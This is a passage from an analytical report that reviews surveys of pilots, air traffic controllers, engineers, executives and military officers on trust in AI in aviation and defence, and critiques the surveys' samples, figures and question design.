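The lowest-scoring scenario is about deskilling. In 2035, an AI keeps aircraft apart over several countries while controllers supervise. They intervene about once a year, in minor events, and train in a simulator every three months. Then a cyberattack disables the AI in heavy daytime traffic, and the controllers have to separate the aircraft themselves.

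The score of 3.62 is the average for the whole air traffic control scenario. EASA asked respondents how comfortable they were with their own skills for handling the failure, how far they trusted those skills and whether they accepted that they were ready, so the score does not measure their overall opinion of AI in air traffic control. Comfort alone averaged 3.52, although the report's summary gives it as 3.62. Of those who answered, 53 per cent were uncomfortable and 32 per cent were comfortable.

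Respondents doubted that they would be a good backup for an AI, which fits the evidence that pilots' skills decline without practice. But many respondents were probably not air traffic controllers, and an engineer who has never done that job should give a low score whether or not an AI has been doing it.

People who rejected this scenario most often asked for regular manual practice, and several thought training alone would not be enough. The German long-haul captains give that view some support, since they flew less accurately even though they had simulator sessions just as often.

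Respondents were more positive about a scenario in which AI took over one controller's work directly. Two controllers currently share responsibility for each sector. In the scenario, an AI called the Digital Executive detects and resolves conflicts and talks to pilots, while a human controller coordinates traffic entering and leaving the sector. About 58 per cent of respondents accepted the scenario and 20 per cent rejected it. Fifty-six per cent had at least a little trust that the AI could ensure safety as well as a human controller, while 24 per cent expressed distrust.

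Of the results described here, this one comes closest to showing how aviation staff feel about a machine taking a colleague's post. But EASA presented the arrangement as "teaming" and asked respondents to imagine being the controller who stays. They might have answered differently if they had been asked to imagine being the controller who leaves.

Berlenga concludes that respondents had no strongly polarised opinions. An average near the midpoint cannot establish this, because people may be undecided or may disagree with each other. Comfort with having an AI monitor a pilot's body averaged 4.22 on a seven-point scale, but the answers were spread almost evenly across the scale, and 31 per cent of people chose either 1 or 7.

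### Pilots on AI in their own cockpit

Airline pilots were much less willing to trust AI as they would a person. *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey of 220 pilots, three-quarters of them airline captains or first officers, conducted between November 2024 and August 2025. Seventeen per cent agreed that they would trust an AI agent's decision as much as a human one, 47 per cent disagreed, and the rest were neutral. A quarter would trust an AI to prevent a mistake without their intervention.

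Fifty-two per cent of the pilots surveyed trusted AI to assist with their tasks, and 93 per cent thought it important to stay informed and be able to override the AI, as their associations demand.

EASA's survey and this one differed in their respondents and questions, so the gap between EASA's 56 per cent and the 17 per cent here does not show that AI is better suited to controlling traffic than to flying. Three-quarters of EASA's respondents worked directly with AI systems, and many were judging somebody else's job, whereas the pilots were judging their own and would be on board if the AI made a mistake. EASA also asked about a specific system, while Miller and colleagues asked about AI in general.

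Miller and colleagues make the pilots sound more confident than they were. They write that 73 per cent believed AI could make accurate and timely decisions and 71 per cent believed it was safe and reliable, but both figures include neutral answers. Without them, the figures were about 35 and 33 per cent. The researchers did not count neutral answers as agreement in the question about human decisions, where doing so would have raised the figure from 17 to 53 per cent.

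The paper describes pilots as thinking highly of AI but trusting it only weakly. Most of this contradiction disappears when neutral answers are counted separately. About a third of the pilots were confident in AI's decisions and about half trusted it to help, which is reasonable for people who expect to check its help.

### Reasons for rejection, and the demand for rules

In EASA's survey, a person rejected a scenario by giving it 1, 2 or 3 for acceptance. The report says that two-thirds of respondents rejected at least one scenario, but its count of 171 out of 231 is 74 per cent. Either figure makes respondents seem more hostile than they were, because each person rated eight scenarios. If a fifth of respondents rejected each scenario, and their answers were independent across scenarios, 83 per cent would reject at least one. The rates for single scenarios are more informative. For example,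 49 per cent did not accept that they would be ready to take over from the failed AI, while 20 per cent rejected the Digital Executive.

EASA asked people who rejected a scenario what would change their minds and whether they had other ethical concerns. Berlenga sorted the replies into 2,395 separate points:

- 30 per cent were about the AI systems themselves, including poor performance, unclear operating conditions and a lack of transparency.
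- 28 per cent were about harm to the people using them, such as job losses, psychological strain and unfair blame.
- 11 per cent were about the use of personal data.
- 6 per cent were about threats to aviation safety.

The remaining points covered skills, training and other matters. The figure for safety is low partly because the categories overlap, since someone who complains that software is unreliable is usually worried about safety too. The method also gives more weight to people who write more. The scenario about monitoring a pilot's body produced 580 points, more than twice as many as the one about deskilling, even though it had a higher average score. Sensors would record the pilot's heart activity, brain activity and eye movements, and only 37 per cent of those who answered trusted that the data would stay private.

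EASA asked about regulation in six of the eight scenarios, leaving out go-arounds and maintenance, and between 80 and 98 per cent of respondents wanted it. The lowest figure was for allocating airport terminals, which does not directly affect safety. Support that high for such a minor matter suggests that the question was easy to agree with. Respondents could answer only yes or no, and EASA did not mention what the rules might cost.

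The regulator was also asking people from its own network whether they wanted regulation, and most of those who said yes thought EASA should oversee it. At least one respondent disagreed, arguing that elected assemblies should decide ethical rules and that EASA should never propose them on its own initiative.

### Who should answer for the AI's failure?

EASA continued the Digital Executive scenario by having the AI let two aircraft get too close. Nobody is hurt, but the incident has to be investigated. Each respondent chose one party to hold responsible and one to hold accountable.

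| Party | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation that deployed the AI (the air navigation service provider) | 34% | 39% |
| Designer of the AI | 23% | 13% |
| Authority that approved or oversaw it | 16% | 27% |
| Manufacturer of the AI | 15% | 15% |
| Human controller working with it | 13% | 6% |

These percentages are shares of respondents, not shares of blame, although the report's summary describes the deploying organisation as "39 % accountable". Respondents had to pick one party even if they thought the organisation and the designer were equally at fault.

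The deploying organisation came first for responsibility partly because EASA listed the AI's designer and manufacturer separately. Together they attracted 38 per cent of respondents, more than the organisation did. The organisation would still lead on accountability if the two were combined, with 39 per cent against their 28.

The human controller was the least popular choice for both questions. EASA's own guidance, however, holds the pilot accountable for the flight at Level 2B, even though the pilot shares authority with the AI. One respondent feared that any mistakes the automation made "would be made mine". A company that wants staff to report an AI's errors needs to decide in advance what will happen to the person who was supervising the AI.

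### High hopes for generative AI

The surveys of pilots and aviation professionals were not specifically about generative AI. Miller and colleagues introduced AI to the pilots using the example of a terrain-warning system, which most pilots would probably call automation. Even at the end of the questionnaire, 39 per cent did not agree that they saw a clear distinction between automation and AI. The pilots may therefore have had different technologies in mind when they answered, such as terrain alarms or chatbots.

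*On Large Language Models in Mission-Critical IT Governance* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey about language models. The 31 respondents work with the rules, security and risk management of computer systems that a country depends on, such as those for military coordination. Multitel, an Italian security company that employs one of the researchers, found them through its contacts. Only four worked in defence or security, and most of the others worked in government or technology.

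All 31 respondents expected language models to improve efficiency at least moderately. The possible answers ran from "no improvements" to "huge improvements", so respondents could not answer that the models would reduce it. About 84 per cent rated current models good or better at dealing with their field's security problems.

Experience does not explain this optimism. Eight of the 31 respondents were not at all familiar with language models, and only ten had used one to analyse data or risks. Five people rated the models below "good", so at least three of the eight must have rated them "good" or better.

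The respondents' most common concerns were privacy, accuracy and bias. They had in mind private models running on an organisation's own computers, so their answers do not apply to public chatbots. One respondent said that confidence was possible only if people did not "rely exclusively on it". Esposito and colleagues had found a reason for this caution in earlier work, when a small detail in a scenario description led a model to invent a threat.

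Executives were optimistic too. *Artificial Intelligence in Aerospace and Defense* (White and Schmidt, 2025) combines interviews with 25 senior executives and survey results from Accenture, the consultancy where Schmidt works. White works for the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), an American trade body. The paper reports that 76 per cent of the industry's organisations saw more business potential in generative AI after a year's experience, and that 87 per cent planned to spend more on it in 2025. In January 2025, 60 per cent of executives expected to use their generative AI systems across the whole organisation, up from 36 per cent in 2024.

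Some of these hopes concern fairly low-risk work. *AI and automation in the aerospace and defence sector*, from Britain's Association for Project Management (APM), reports a November 2024 survey of 61 project professionals. Of these, 72 per cent said AI tools had improved project outcomes, and 11 per cent said the tools had hindered them. But APM says the industry was using AI mainly in early planning, to prepare documents and bids. AI can help a project by speeding up a bid without making any safety-critical judgement.

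### Engineers who do not wait for approval

Molex's figure of 79 per cent for unapproved AI use covers only engineers whose companies had approved no AI tools, and most companies had approved some. The approval rate was 72 per cent in the United States, 87 per cent in France and 89 per cent in Germany. If the 79 per cent applied equally in each country, about 22 per cent of American engineers, 10 per cent of French engineers and 9 per cent of German engineers would be using AI at a company that had approved none. Unapproved use could be higher, because an engineer with one approved tool may also use unapproved ones.

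The engineers used AI mainly to save time. They used public tools for routine work such as writing code. For harder tasks, such as checking the quality of electronic signals, they used approved design software with built-in AI. Their managers worried about inaccurate results, ownership of the work, and designs leaking to public models. One aerospace executive told White and Schmidt that the company had "blocked external LLMs", but a block on office computers does not stop an engineer from describing a problem to a chatbot on a phone.

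Unapproved use also weakens human review. If an engineer copies a formula for the load on a bracket from a chatbot into a design calculation without saying so, the reviewer will think a colleague derived it and have no particular reason to look for an invented constant. If the bracket later cracks, nobody can search for other designs that relied on the same model, because there is no record of its use. Punishing engineers who admit to using AI could make this worse by encouraging others to hide it.

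Molex recommends approved tools as the solution and points out that French engineers, whose companies approve AI more often, also use it more often. In France, 66 per cent of engineers used it frequently, compared with 52 per cent in the United States. But heavy use may have come first and led companies to approve tools. More frequent use is also not necessarily safer. A company would need to know whether engineers stopped using unapproved tools once they had an approved one.

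Among engineers, 43 per cent of frequent AI users had significant concerns about the technology, compared with 17 per cent of occasional users. *The promise and perils of adopting artificial intelligence (AI)* (Aerospace Manufacturing and Design, 2025) gives a fuller breakdown, in which the share with any concern hardly varied: 81 per cent of frequent users, 80 per cent of occasional users and 82 per cent of non-users. Frequent users may have more serious concerns because they have seen more errors, or because an error matters more in their work.

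### What executives worry about

Aerospace and defence executives seem at least as worried about adopting AI too slowly as too fast. In Protiviti's *Soaring demand and budgets present opportunities for aerospace and defense leaders*, their main AI concerns for 2026 were failing to deploy it at a competitive pace (29 per cent), an uncertain return on investment (29 per cent) and risks from outside suppliers (27 per cent). Cyber threats ranked first among all near-term risks.

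These worries differ from those of the pilots, who wanted to be able to override AI, and of EASA's respondents, who wanted to keep their skills and avoid unfair blame. The difference comes partly from the questions. Protiviti, a consultancy, asked board members and executives about risks and opportunities for their organisations, while Miller and colleagues asked pilots about decisions on the flight deck. An executive who chose slow deployment as a concern may also care a great deal about safety.

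Molex describes the opposite division, with engineers pressing ahead and leaders holding them back. Both accounts can be right, because front-line jobs differ. A design engineer who uses AI to write code finishes earlier and normally has colleagues and tests to catch a mistake. A controller or pilot gives up some authority to the AI and may have only seconds to correct a mistake. The design engineers' enthusiasm is therefore not good evidence that pilots or controllers would welcome AI.

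A company's strategy is also a poor guide to how its staff work. BAE Systems' *Four in five Defence decision makers put AI at the forefront* (2025) reports that 82 per cent of 540 decision makers and engineers in nine countries put AI at the forefront of their digital strategies. Yet only 12 per cent described their digital management of equipment such as ships and aircraft as advanced or optimised.

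Executives discuss replacing staff with AI more often than anyone asks staff about it. White and Schmidt write that generative AI could automate 28 per cent of the hours employees work in the industry's functional roles, but they also insist that an AI-ready workforce is not one that AI replaces. If a company with 1,000 such employees automated 28 per cent of their hours and found them no other work, it would need 280 fewer people. Whether those people keep their jobs depends on what managers do with the time saved, which we cannot infer from executives' hopes for AI.

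### Approving AI without trusting it

Armed forces can adopt AI that their officers distrust. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College called this a serious problem.

His later work examines what their trust depends on. In October 2023 he ran an experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where the American military draws its future generals and admirals from (*AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko, 2026). He used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random. For example, one system might act alone under strict international rules, while another needs a person's approval but has looser rules. By comparing many of these judgements, a researcher can estimate how much each feature matters without asking people to explain their motives.

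*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that the officers' trust in a system depended on its technical characteristics, how effective they thought it would be and how it was regulated. Overall, they questioned the merits of teaming people with machines in an imagined war against a powerful opponent. Lushenko and the philosopher Rob Sparrow also studied cadets, in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024).

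It can be rational to approve a system one distrusts. An officer may think that a flawed tool is better than none, or that the enemy will have something similar. Distrust can help if it makes people check the output. But the analyst with 90 seconds for each building has little time to act on her doubts, and a commander who has already approved the software may assume that the analyst is satisfied with it.

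Lushenko argued in Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* that distrust can also make military technology underperform, for example because users take longer to approve targets. That delay is a useful check, however, if the target is wrong.

The same gap appears among design engineers. In Molex's survey, 98 per cent of respondents thought that AI would be beneficial and 81 per cent had concerns about it, so at least 79 per cent held both views. A supplier or a union could therefore cite the same survey as proof of support for AI or opposition to it.

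### How reliable are the figures?

| Survey | Sample | Date of answers | Sponsor or researchers | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlenga | 231 aviation professionals linked to AI | Closed January 2024 | EASA | Comfort, trust and acceptance in eight scenarios | Average 4.4 out of 7 |
| Miller and colleagues | 220 pilots | November 2024 to August 2025 | University researchers | Trust AI's decision as much as a human's? | 17% yes |
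| Esposito and colleagues | 31 IT governance practitioners | Published 2024 | University researchers and Multitel | Will language models improve efficiency? | All said at least moderately |
| White and Schmidt | 25 executives, plus Accenture surveys | Published June 2025 | AIA and Accenture | Spend more on generative AI in 2025? | 87% yes |
| Molex | 1,021 design engineering staff | June to July 2025 | Molex, which makes connectors | Use AI without company-approved tools? | 79% of engineers at companies with none |
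| BAE Systems | 540 decision makers and engineers | April to May 2025 | BAE Systems | Is AI at the forefront of digital strategy? | 82% yes |
| APM | 61 British project professionals | November 2024 | APM | Has AI improved project outcomes? | 72% yes |
| Protiviti | Aerospace and defence executives, from 1,540 across all industries | For its 2026 report | Protiviti | What are the main AI concerns? | Slow deployment and uncertain return, 29% each |
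| Lushenko | Officers at two US war colleges | October 2023 | Academic researcher | What shapes trust in military AI? | Technical features, effectiveness and oversight |

If these had all been random samples, the margin of error on a percentage, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, would be at most about 3 points for Molex's 1,021 respondents, 7 for the pilots, 13 for APM's project professionals and 18 for the 31 IT practitioners. The maximum for a random sample of *n* people is about 98 ÷ √*n* points.

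People chose whether to take part in most of these surveys, which can bias the results, and a larger sample does not correct for that. Suppose half of all pilots trust AI. If one in ten of those who trust it answers a survey, but two in ten of those who distrust it do, only a third of the answers will express trust. Nobody knows in which direction this may have biased the real surveys. EASA's AI network probably attracted people interested in AI, while a survey about trust in AI may attract pilots who are angry about it.

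Random samples are especially hard to obtain in defence. Esposito and colleagues explain that people in such jobs are often told not to take part in research, and that they needed lengthy authorisation to get even 31 answers. This justifies the small sample, but the percentages are still imprecise.

Several sponsors sell what their surveys recommend. Molex concludes that a good AI strategy starts with trusted hardware, then describes its own connectors and cables. BAE Systems uses its results to promote a data product that includes AI, and Accenture and Protiviti sell advice on adopting AI. This doesn't make their numbers false, but a sponsor chooses what to ask and which answers to put in the headline, even when it uses an outside polling company, as BAE Systems and APM did with Censuswide.

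At least one prominent figure cannot be right as described. White and Schmidt write that 98 per cent of aerospace organisations are changing their talent strategies because of AI, and cite their own executive interviews. They held 25 interviews, so the nearest possible results are 96 and 100 per cent. The figure may come from a larger survey and have the wrong footnote, but a reader cannot tell. White and Schmidt also used Copilot and ChatGPT to help transcribe the interviews and summarise their main themes.

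The answers are also old. EASA's respondents answered in January 2024, before nearly all the language models whose test results appear above were released. Even the pilots' survey closed in August 2025, before the Minab strike and the launch of SMART. Since then, better models may have increased trust, and those events may have reduced it. Opinions about an imagined air traffic system in 2035 probably go out of date more slowly than opinions about current chatbots.

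The surveys that asked specifically about generative AI mostly reached executives and IT staff, while those that reached pilots and controllers grouped different kinds of AI together. Both groups of surveys are therefore weak evidence of what people who make safety-critical judgements think of generative AI, and even weaker evidence of how they would feel about handing those judgements over.

### What a good survey would ask

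Researchers could start with a better sample by inviting people at random from aviation authorities' registers of licensed pilots, controllers and mechanics. They would need to follow up with those who do not reply and compare late answers with early ones, since large differences would suggest that the people who never answered also differ. They would need about 385 answers from each profession for a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

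Survey questions should name a task and a type of system. Researchers could ask technicians whether they would use a torque value from a language model without opening the manual, rather than whether they trust AI. They could then ask about software that copies the value from the manual and displays the page. The answer options should include "worse" and "don't know", and researchers should report neutral answers separately.

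Questions about recent behaviour would be more useful than questions about feelings. A traffic manager could report how many of the last ten recommendations she compared with another source, and how many she rejected. For replacement, researchers could ask three things:

1. Has your employer cut a post, or left one empty, because of AI?
2. Does software now make a judgement that you used to make?
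3. Do you approve outputs that you have not had time to check?

Some people will not answer the third question honestly, or admit to using unapproved tools, if they fear punishment. Researchers can protect them by having each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and tell the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is an admission. If 700 out of 1,000 engineers say "yes", about 500 of those answers come from heads. The other 200 come from the roughly 500 engineers who told the truth, so about 40 per cent use unapproved tools.

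Executives and staff at the same companies should answer the same questions. If managers believed that reviewers checked every recommendation and the reviewers said they checked half, the company would have found a serious safety problem without waiting for an accident. Repeating the questions each year would show whether the gap was growing.

A questionnaire alone is not enough to measure skills, because people can overrate their own, as the pilots in Gillen's study did. Researchers could ask air traffic controllers how confident they are that they could take over from a failed AI, then switch off the AI in a simulator and measure how well they keep the aircraft apart.
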